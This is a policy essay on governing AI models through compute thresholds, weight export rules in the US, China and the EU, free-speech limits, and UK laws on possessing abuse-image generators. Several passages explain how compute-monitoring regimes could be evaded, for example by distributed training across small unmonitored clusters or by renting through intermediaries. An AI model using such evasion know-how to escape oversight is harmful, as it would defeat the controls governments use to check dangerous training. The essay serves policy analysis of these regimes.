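The rule addresses several ways of hiding the real customer. It counts the combined capacity of data centres that share work over a network, and it covers access through an intermediary, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre that changes how it uses its chips after delivery may need permission at that point. Existing data centres that serve the restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

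Suppliers are also expected to keep records of the data centre's customer checks. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before going ahead. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule extends to customers who train or provide models for a restricted company.

The legal basis is less settled than the technical definition. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit authority over such services. The House has passed the bill, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from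 indirect access* (2026), but it is not yet law.

The threshold is much better suited to limiting training than to limiting use. Suppose 750 H100s each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of their peak at the 16-bit precision common in training. In a year they would perform

750 × 4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations

At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. Running a finished model needs far fewer chips. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 TB, and an H100 has 80 GB of memory. If each copy used 32 chips, which leaves some working memory, the same 750 chips could run 23 copies at once.

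The rule also depends on the customer's nationality rather than the model, so it does not cover an American who rents a small server to run a dangerous open model. A broader identity rule could help police find that person after a crime, but providers would have to record the identities of millions of ordinary customers. They would still not know which model a customer was running unless they inspected the customer's work.

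### Reporting large training runs

Compute thresholds place duties on developers instead of customers. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), and gives its developer extra obligations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Ansari finds that the EU rules, the US order and the UK's voluntary code place no duties on inference.

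For a standard language model, a common approximation gives the amount of computation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

FLOP to process or write one token ≈ 2 × active parameters

Training a hypothetical model with 104 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold. Generating a million tokens with the finished model would take about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, some 60 million times less. One person's use of the model would therefore fall far below any threshold designed for training.

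The amount of training is also an imperfect measure of danger, because developers can make a model more capable by building on an existing one or by letting it use more computation on each answer. Ansari suggests that an ability that normally needs 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 in a model that tries a problem repeatedly and reasons for longer. He considers thresholds useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, but insufficient on their own.

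To enforce a threshold without relying on developers' reports, a data centre would have to tell training from inference. The two usually put different loads on the hardware. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging updates to the model's weights. Inference uses many small groups of chips that work separately, and the load rises and falls with demand.

Modern training blurs this distinction. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and then learns from the ones that score well, so inference makes up much of the run. An inspector could tell more by reading the programs or the weights, but the company would then have to reveal trade secrets and perhaps its customers' data. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that less intrusive methods exist as prototypes but must become much more robust before rival states could rely on them.

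### Why training is easier to control than use

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide they must. He bases his argument on the difference in scale between training a leading model, which may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and running it, which takes only a few. If running one copy takes eight chips, training takes between 1,250 and 12,500 times as many.

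A site with 100,000 AI chips is hard to hide because it needs a great deal of electricity and chips from very few manufacturers. A site with eight chips can fit in an ordinary server room, and governments would have to find every such site. Barnett concludes that preventing the training of a dangerous model is far easier than controlling its use afterwards.

He includes models that could do much of the work of AI research, even if they could not cause a catastrophe themselves, because someone could use them to develop a more dangerous model. He also thinks that deleting a dangerous model would not be enough, because a government could not prove to its rivals that every copy was gone. Training leaves copies of the weights on many machines, and the leading open models are only about 1 TB.

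His plan builds on Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability while keeping current safe systems available. As Barnett summarises the regime, governments would

- ban training above a set amount of computation;
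- move all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres;
- use hardware monitoring to check that the chips were not doing prohibited training;
- track the production of new chips so that they went only to monitored sites;
- restrict research that would make the threshold less effective;
- check one another's compliance.

The duty to move chips applies only to clusters of a certain size or larger, so it would not cover an ordinary laptop or gaming computer. People could also keep running existing models. This makes the plan much less intrusive for private users than scanning their computers, but it works only if no dangerous model can run on the exempt machines.

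If someone released the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett thinks it very likely that an unmonitored cluster could run it, and that preventing this could become effectively impossible. Governments would have to monitor even small clusters, which he warns may be prohibitively difficult. He therefore recommends selling fewer AI chips directly to small buyers and encouraging them to rent from large data centres. That would make the chips easier to track, but fewer people could run large models on hardware they control.

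The difference between training and running a model is a strong argument for acting early, and it doesn't depend on MIRI's view of extinction. It is less certain that governments could control training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. States would also have to convince rivals that they were not hiding chips at military sites. Barnett cites the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union as a partial precedent for inspections to verify this.

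### How better methods weaken a threshold

A fixed threshold becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, a range wide enough to support very different forecasts.

As an illustration, take a training run of 10^26 FLOP and a processor that sustains 10^14 operations a second, roughly the speed of a powerful gaming card. The run would take

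10^26 ÷ 10^14 = 10^12 seconds ≈ 32,000 years

If the computation needed falls by the same factor every year, the time until the run would fit into one year on that processor is

years of progress = log(32,000) ÷ log(yearly factor)

If the computing needed for the run fell 3-fold each year, it would take 9.4 years for the run to come within reach of one such processor. If it fell 60-fold each year, it would take 2.5 years. With 100 such processors working together perfectly, the run would have to shrink by a factor of only 320.

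| Yearly fall in computation needed | One processor | 100 processors |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9.4 years | 5.3 years |
| 10-fold | 4.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold | 2.5 years | 1.4 years |

These times are only illustrative. A gaming card may have too little memory to train the model at all, and methods that save computation in a huge data centre may save less on a small machine. Progress could also slow. But the example ignores improvements in processors, which would shorten the times.

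Governments could respond by lowering the threshold. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability fell 3-fold each year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to drop to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP after five years to keep covering that level. The rule would then apply to many more universities and small companies. Barnett says that if progress continued until a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, control through computing power would probably become infeasible.

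This is why the regime he describes also restricts research. One way to enforce that would be to track the relatively few people able to advance the field and interview them regularly about their work. This would affect people who own no AI chips, and it would lose much of its value once AI systems could do the research themselves.

### Training across many small sites

Developers may also be able to avoid large data centres without reducing the total computation. About 32,000 processors, each performing 10^14 operations a second, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year if they lost no time to coordination. If the processors were spread over hundreds of sites, every site might fall below the size at which monitoring begins.

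The main obstacle is communication, because in ordinary training the chips combine their results after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters at 16 bits each, exchanging the 200 GB of updates would take about 27 minutes over a connection of one gigabit a second. If the computation in each step takes 10 seconds, the chips would be idle nearly all the time.

Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. With 500 steps between exchanges, each site would train for 83 minutes and then spend 27 minutes sending its updates. Compressing the updates, or sending them while training continues, would reduce the wait further.

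The technique works at modest scale. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines across three continents. By the formula above, training it on 1 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the EU threshold. Barnett reports that leading AI companies and smaller groups were still publishing more efficient methods in 2026. He sees a risk that further progress could allow someone to train a catastrophically dangerous model entirely on small, unmonitored clusters, but does not suggest that anyone has done so.

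Governments could try to prevent it by limiting the memory or size of unmonitored clusters, but a lower limit would bring more privately owned machines under control. Barnett also suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, though he expects skilled operators might be able to disguise them. His last option is for intelligence agencies to search for the operations directly.

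## Laws against publishing and exporting model weights

Before release, a model's weights are usually on one company's servers. A law that applies at this stage has to control only that company, which has an address, assets and managers whom a court can punish.

A government can require a licence before a developer publishes weights or sends them abroad. If the developer is in another country, the government can instead bar domestic companies from hosting or using the model, or stop its own agencies from buying it. The United States wrote an export control for closed weights and then dropped it, China has drafted a broader one, and the European Union puts duties on developers without requiring them to get permission first.

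### How US export law treats published files

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS runs, cover software and technical information as well as goods, but they generally exclude anything already public. According to *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, software counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on a public website is enough.

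Openly releasing a model's weights takes them outside export rules. A company may need a licence to send unpublished weights to one customer in Beijing, because that is an export of technology, but it needs no licence to post the same file for anyone to download, including people in Beijing. If a developer shares weights only with approved applicants who promise not to redistribute them, as Meta did with the first LLaMA, the weights might not count as published.

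The regulations make two exceptions. The first keeps some encryption software under control even after publication, unless its source code is public and meets certain conditions. The second covers files posted online that a 3D printer or milling machine can use directly to make a gun or its frame. BIS could in principle write a third exception for model weights. The gun exception is the closer precedent, because it depends on what a machine can do with the file. A rule for weights would bind only people within reach of US law.

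### The 2025 rule on closed weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the first US export control on AI models. It covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Exporters needed a licence to send the weights to any country, according to National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally approve exports to a short list of allies and refuse the rest. The rule also applied to weights that foreign companies produced in data centres with controlled chips.

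Open-weight models were exempt. So were closed models less powerful than the best open one, even above 10^26 operations, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Measured by training computation, the threshold was roughly

threshold for closed weights = the larger of 10^26 and the operations used to train the most advanced open model

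If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the export control would no longer have applied to closed models trained with fewer. Denying a country a model has little point when it can download a better one. But a single open release, from any country, could therefore have loosened the control on every closed developer.

The rule had a separate test for companies that trained an open model further and kept the result closed. It applied only when the extra training used more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was larger. If that open model had been trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit would have been 5 × 10^25, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

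Companies were supposed to start complying with the rule on May 15, 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but left the text in the regulations. A July 2026 analysis in the National Law Review compared the unused control on weights to a breaker switched off but left wired in the panel. Commerce could have revived the control without notice.

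BIS finally removed the control in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, and that also restricted remote access to chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the rule also removed the provision for weights produced abroad. US export rules therefore no longer have a control specifically for model weights, and they don't require federal review before a company posts weights publicly.

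The Commerce Department can still restrict model weights through the conditions it sets on chip export licenses. In January 2026 it agreed to consider exports of H200-class chips to China case by case. According to the National Law Review analysis, one condition was that cloud companies receiving the chips promise not to transfer weights trained on them.

### The order that took two hosted models offline

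Commerce has also acted against particular models without publishing a rule. On June 12, 2026, it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

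A second letter on June 26 exempted certain "trusted partners". Fable returned on July 1 with extra safeguards, but Mythos was still available only to approved US institutions that month, according to the National Law Review. The Commerce Department never published either letter.

The order took effect almost at once because Anthropic hosted both models itself. If Anthropic had already published the weights, it could not have recalled them. Moonshot released Kimi K3 about two weeks after Fable came back and published its weights soon afterwards, so nobody can shut down that model in the same way.

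It is less clear whether Commerce could use such a letter to stop an American company from publishing weights. Export law covers unpublished weights, so Commerce would have something to regulate, but the company could reply that posting a file publicly takes it outside the regulations. Commerce would have a stronger case if it first wrote an exception for weights like the one for gun files.

### Bans on buying and using Chinese models

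The US government can't require a company in Beijing or Hangzhou to get a license before releasing a model. It can only restrict what happens to the model in the United States, and government purchasing is the easiest place to start. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025, and the federal government has since ordered civilian agencies to remove it. A bill called the No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would extend such bans to AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with exceptions for purposes such as research.

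Agencies can enforce these bans well on their own computers. A ban on DeepSeek can cover the company's app, its model weights or both. The app sends users' data to the company's servers in China, and blocking it stops that. A copy of the weights on an agency's own server sends nothing back, so banning it would need other reasons, such as hidden flaws, political bias in its answers or dependence on a Chinese supplier.

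Purchasing bans can also apply to domestic companies. In February 2026 the president directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. A court blocked parts of the action a month later, according to the National Law Review. Governments have wide freedom to choose their suppliers, but courts can evidently limit it.

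Some proposals would also restrict private users. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit imports of AI technology from China. Its wording was so broad that it might have made downloading DeepSeek's weights illegal. The bill has not become law. Congress could also pass a narrower law forbidding American companies to host listed models. This would remove the models from Hugging Face but not from Chinese sites such as ModelScope.

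A ban on Chinese models would affect a large part of the open ecosystem. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for about 40% of new derivatives on Hugging Face. According to the same National Law Review analysis, the United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Qwen, and Singapore moved its SEA-LION project to a Qwen base. Fingerprints could often show where such models' weights came from, but lawmakers would still have to decide how much Chinese ancestry makes a model Chinese.

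Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to a November article in the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It would therefore block the models it covered before there were any weights to publish. The bill has not become law, and Congress has little power over developers in China.

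### China's draft export controls

China's government has far more direct power over the companies that make most of the leading open models. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control catalogue. Companies would need a licence to export 26 of the 40 and could not export the other 14.

A large model would fall under the licensing requirement if it met any one of three tests, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy:

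- its training used at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten, either overall or on a narrower measure such as safety, training efficiency or how often people use it.

The licence would cover the weights and also source code, architecture, important intermediate versions and methods for speeding up training or inference.

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by October 20. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the amount. Four recent models passed the second test, including Kimi K3. The two tests give different answers because training computation depends on a model's active parameters, not its total. By the usual approximation, a model with 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, would reach 10^26 FLOP only after training on

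10^26 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^14 tokens

That is 160 trillion tokens, eight times as many as in the earlier example of a model just above the EU threshold.

A developer could avoid the parameter test by building a model with slightly fewer than 2 trillion parameters. The ranking test is harder to avoid, but it is also harder to apply because the draft doesn't name a ranking body and rankings often differ. Many rankings also require a model to be available already, so a developer might learn that it needed a licence only after releasing the weights.

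The draft restricts open releases much less than these tests suggest. Technology that is already public through open release or academic papers would be exempt. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that new open releases would get automatic licences, and that the ministry said exports could go ahead once registered. Foreign customers could also keep using restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, though a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence, according to the ministry's full answers in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

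An automatic licence would give the government a record of each release but would not stop it. The licence could become a barrier if officials later made approval less automatic. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what the promise of immediate clearance would mean in practice.

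One outright prohibition covers AI that generates malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection, if it meets set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Another covers models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese law. Models trained on "important data", the next category down, would need a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) describes an exception if such data make up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets several other conditions. A model could therefore be subject to export control because of its training data, even if the data never left China.

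### Registration and the response of Chinese developers

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue comes into force, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies. This applies when they sell the technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control, and in any other case the commerce ministry specifies. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Chinese law firm, gives a licence to use model weights as an example of such licensing. Companies must also register exports that were already under way when the requirement took effect.

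ChinaTalk found no precedent for such interim registration in earlier revisions of the catalogue. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases, since the publisher has no contract with each person who downloads the file. By October 22, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to a state-media account cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The requirement evidently delayed them by no more than a few days.

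The exemption for public technology also gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules are final. During the consultation, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well above the draft's parameter limit. The timing may be a coincidence, because Moonshot was already releasing large open models.

Other companies became more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release. They link these moves to the draft and other government signals, though Alibaba could also have commercial reasons to keep its best model closed.

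The consultation ended on November 15. Five days later, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reported that the list of technologies and the activities that companies must register were both still unsettled. If more Chinese developers follow Alibaba, the draft will have done more to limit new open models than the American rule, which exempted open models.

### What the European Union requires

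The EU's AI Act doesn't require a licence to publish a model, but it places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. These companies must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that limit use to research or non-commercial purposes, and those that require very large businesses to get separate permission, so many models that people call open may not qualify.

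The exemption also ends for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers must test these models, including with deliberate attacks, and reduce any serious risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The largest Chinese models that ChinaTalk describes, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would be above this threshold but far below the Chinese and former American thresholds.

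Some of these duties fit open models poorly, because a developer can't see most incidents involving downloaded copies. From August 2026, the Commission can fine developers under the Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require them to withdraw a model from the market. Withdrawal could remove the model from hosting platforms and businesses in Europe, but not from private disks.

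People who modify a model rarely take on these duties. Under the guidelines, they normally become its legal provider only if they use more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation, so the uploaders of the altered models that 10a Labs counted would generally stay below the threshold. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on users.

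| Rule | Threshold | Treatment of open weights | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26 operations | Exempt | Rescinded in November, never enforced |
| China's draft catalogue | 10^26 FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or global top ten | Automatic licences for new releases; public technology exempt | Draft, with interim registration in force |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP for systemic risk | Lighter duties below the threshold, full duties above it | In force |

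### The encryption cases

A US law against publishing weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a kind of weapon and required a licence to export it. Posting the code online counted as exporting it, because foreigners could download it.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented, along with its source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him, two to one. It found that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection in court.

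The court stressed that it was not ruling that all software is speech. It then withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before that happened.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for a course he taught. In 2000 another appeals court agreed with him that the First Amendment protects source code. But it added that the government, with a strong enough reason, could regulate what code does when a computer runs it. The court sent the case back because the export rules had changed, so neither case settled how far the government could go in controlling published code.

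A year later, a third appeals court showed how such a control could survive. Film studios had sued the hacker magazine 2600 for posting a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The court accepted that the code was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. Copies were still easy to find despite the order.

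### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code because they work mainly as instructions for a machine. Programmers write and read source code, but nobody writes weights by hand or learns much by reading them.

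Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* uses this distinction to argue that a law against sharing dangerous weights would regulate the weights for what they enable people to do, because weights generally express nothing. Courts have repeatedly upheld such laws even for source code, as in the DVD case. If the argument is right, a law against publishing models with a proven ability to help make biological weapons would probably survive a court challenge.

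Another essay in Lawfare bases the case for protection on what language models produce. It argues that language models are models of expressive activity and therefore have a claim to be "pure speech". Restrictions on them would then face strict scrutiny, the hardest test in US constitutional law. The government would have to show a compelling reason for the law and prove that a narrower one would not do. The essay accepts that this argument is contestable, and that lawmakers could still regulate AI systems if they defined precisely what they were regulating.

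People also publish weights to communicate. Researchers share them so that others can check a result or study how a model works, and a description in a paper cannot fully replace them. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) told the US government that the government might have to tailor any rules for open models to meet First Amendment limits. A law that restricts publishing weights could interfere with scientific exchange even if the numbers themselves have no expressive content.

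The Supreme Court has ruled both ways on restrictions on foreign media. In 1965 it struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda sent from abroad. In 2025 it upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, mainly because of the data the app collected on Americans. A ban on DeepSeek's app could rely on the TikTok decision, but that decision would be a much weaker basis for banning downloaded weights, which send no data to China.

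The argument that weights are mostly functional seems stronger, so a law limited to models with demonstrated dangerous abilities would probably have a good chance of being upheld. A ban on publishing all large models would be much harder to defend, because it would stop much harmless research and use. A law against models that express particular political views would probably fail. Restrictions on AI research papers, which the plan Barnett describes might involve, would face the strongest objection, because the papers are plainly speech.

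### What a licensing law would need

The First Amendment also limits how officials may decide licence applications. US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which stops people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a licensing body must decide quickly, that a court must be able to review a refusal promptly, and that the censor must prove its case. Officials also need clear standards, so that they can't refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant.

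*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that a licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. These protections would make the system more likely to survive a later ruling that weights are speech. They would also protect developers from arbitrary licensing decisions, however the courts ruled.

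The June order against Anthropic would be a poor template for such a system. The Commerce Department acted through unpublished letters, with no public standard that other developers could use to predict whether their models would face a similar order. A licensing law could instead name the dangerous abilities, specify the tests and set a deadline for the decision. Developers could then appeal to a court that could review the test results.

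Deadlines are harder to set for weights than for films, because testing what a model can do after someone has fine-tuned it for harm may take weeks or months. Allowing publication whenever officials miss the deadline could lead to the irreversible release of a dangerous model, but prohibiting it until they finish would let them block a harmless model by working slowly. A possible compromise is a fixed review period that officials can extend only by persuading a judge that the model is probably dangerous.

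Even a court order may not last long once the information is available elsewhere. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the American magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. A US licensing law would have the same weakness if a foreign developer could publish an equally capable model, as Chinese developers now tend to do within months.

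## Laws against possessing a model

A law against possessing a model covers copies that people already have, which a law licensing publishers does not. Governments have long banned the possession of drugs, certain weapons and images of child sexual abuse, and in April 2026 the United Kingdom passed a law against possessing some AI models.

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. UK law already covered the images themselves. A picture that looks like a photograph of a child counts as a "pseudo-photograph" even if software made it and no real child was involved, as a lawyer explains in Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

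However, the older offences covered pictures but not models, a gap the Home Office describes in *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026). Offenders train ordinary image generators further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, then sell the resulting models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and reports such material, found one web page with links to models that imitated 128 named victims.

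### What section 72 covers

The offence for England and Wales, in section 72 of the Act, applies to any "thing" made for this purpose. The definition includes "a program, information in electronic form and a service". Model weights and small LoRA add-ons are information in electronic form, and a website that generates the images on request is a service. The offence also covers things that only help someone create the images. This might include a set of pictures prepared for fine-tuning, but no court has ruled on that.

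The main limit on the offence is the phrase "made or adapted", which refers to the purpose for which someone built or changed the model, not to everything it can do. An ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion therefore remains legal, although people can misuse it. The Home Office says the offence will not criminalise AI developers and targets offenders who optimise models to produce abuse images.

Britain's Prevention of Crime Act 1953 uses the same two words, defining an offensive weapon as an article "made or adapted" for causing injury, but it also includes any article that the person carrying it intends to use that way. A kitchen knife can therefore be an offensive weapon if the person carrying it intends to injure someone with it. Section 72 has no test of intention, so someone who keeps an unmodified image generator and plans to misuse it does not commit the possession offence. They would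 commit a different crime as soon as they made an illegal image.

Prosecutors do not have to show that the holder meant to use the model. Instead, the holder can escape conviction by proving one of several defences:

- they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the model was for;
- someone sent it to them unasked, and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time;
- they had it in order to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings;
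- they were working for the intelligence agencies or for Ofcom, the online safety regulator.

There is no general defence of legitimate reason, although Part 5 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* provides one for Scotland's new offence of possessing written advice on making such images. A university or AI company that wanted to study one of these models would have to argue that it was preventing crime, or rely on a separate part of the Act that lets ministers authorise organisations to hold such models for testing.

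Internet companies get broader protection. A network operator does not commit the offence by carrying a user's file. A hosting platform such as Hugging Face is not liable if it did not know what the file was when the user uploaded it, and promptly removes it or disables access after finding out. Section 72 gives platforms a strong reason to act on complaints but does not require them to search for prohibited models. The protection covers storing what users provide, so a company that ran such a model for visitors on its own servers might not qualify.

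The offence was probably not yet in force in early December 2026. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on April 29, but section 72 begins only when the Secretary of State sets a date under section 255. Scotland's ministers and Northern Ireland's justice department decide when their own versions start. None of the three versions had a start date in late August. Other parts of the Act have started since then, including powers against anti-social behaviour on October 26, according to Mondaq's *Crime And Police Act 2026* (2026), but the government does not appear to have announced a date for section 72.

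The new offence will probably also apply to copies downloaded before it takes effect. In November the Act banned possession of certain kinds of extreme pornography, and the Ministry of Justice treats possession as a continuing act. People who had already saved such images therefore had to delete them, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today*. By the same reasoning, someone who downloaded a prohibited model in 2024 would commit the new offence by keeping it.

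### Why a general model is harder to define

Section 72 can use a simple definition because a model trained to make abuse images has one obvious use, and that use is already a crime. A language model that can find flaws in software can help both an attacker and the company that needs to fix them, and its maker probably intended it to help the company.

Parliament was more cautious even with some other image tools. The government's overview of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists making, adapting, supplying and offering "nudification tools", which make fake nude pictures of people, as covered by the Act's ban, but does not list possessing them.

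If lawmakers applied the words "made or adapted" to language models, the law would cover models that someone had openly altered for crime, such as the version of GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face removed, which was labelled for offensive hacking. It would be much less clear whether the law covered a model with its refusals removed, because such a model also answers harmless questions. Uploaders would have a good reason to stop advertising illegal uses, and prosecutors would then lose their easiest evidence of purpose.

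A law could instead ban any model with a particular ability, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. But a laptop owner can't tell whether a model has that ability by looking at the file, and proper tests take experts weeks. Section 72's defence, if the law kept it, would protect nearly every ordinary user, because they would have no cause to suspect what their model could do. Without that defence, people could go to prison even though they had no practical way of knowing their model was illegal.

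A public list of banned models would give fairer warning, much as drug laws name particular substances. Anyone could check a file's hash against the list. Derivatives would still be hard to prosecute, because prosecutors would have to prove that a file came from a listed model. A fingerprint test with a false positive rate of 1% would not be enough for a conviction by itself, though an expert could combine several tests with other evidence from the computer.

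Britain's law on hacking tools depends on intention. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to obtain a program in order to commit a hacking offence, but not merely to have one. Security professionals can therefore keep the same tools as criminals. This is probably the fairest approach for general AI, but it requires evidence of what the owner planned, such as messages or attempted attacks. The police would seldom have that evidence about someone who had only downloaded a file.

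### Senator Hawley's bill

Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, a bill of January 2025, would instead have restricted models by country of origin. It would have banned imports of AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after it became law. News reports warned that people could get 20 years in prison for downloading DeepSeek. That figure came from US export-control law, which punishes wilful violations with up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

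However, the ban covered importing a model but not possessing one. Someone who had downloaded DeepSeek before the ban took effect could apparently have kept it. For later copies, prosecutors would have had to prove that the defendant brought the file in from abroad, which could be difficult if it came from an American server or a friend's portable drive. In a possession case, by contrast, the file itself is much of the evidence.

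A model's origin is easier to establish than its purpose or ability, but it is a poor indicator of how dangerous the model is. The bill could apply to a small Chinese model that translates recipes but not to an American model altered for hacking. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### How police find people who have a model

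Unless they scan everyone's computer, investigators usually identify a person first and find the files afterwards. Many cases start with a tip from a company. Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports under UK Online Safety Act* describes regulations that now require certain online services to report child sexual abuse content to the National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads the UK's work against serious crime. These reports mostly concern material that people share, but they can lead police to the computer that made it. Companies have nothing to report when someone generates images and never shares them.

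Investigators can also trace payments. In 2019 American, British and South Korean authorities announced 337 arrests of people linked to Welcome to Video, a site that sold abuse videos, after investigators traced its users' Bitcoin payments. People who buy or sell specialised models run a similar risk. Hosting sites may also have a record of who downloaded a model, particularly if users had to share contact details first. A copy passed between friends on a portable drive leaves no payment or download record.

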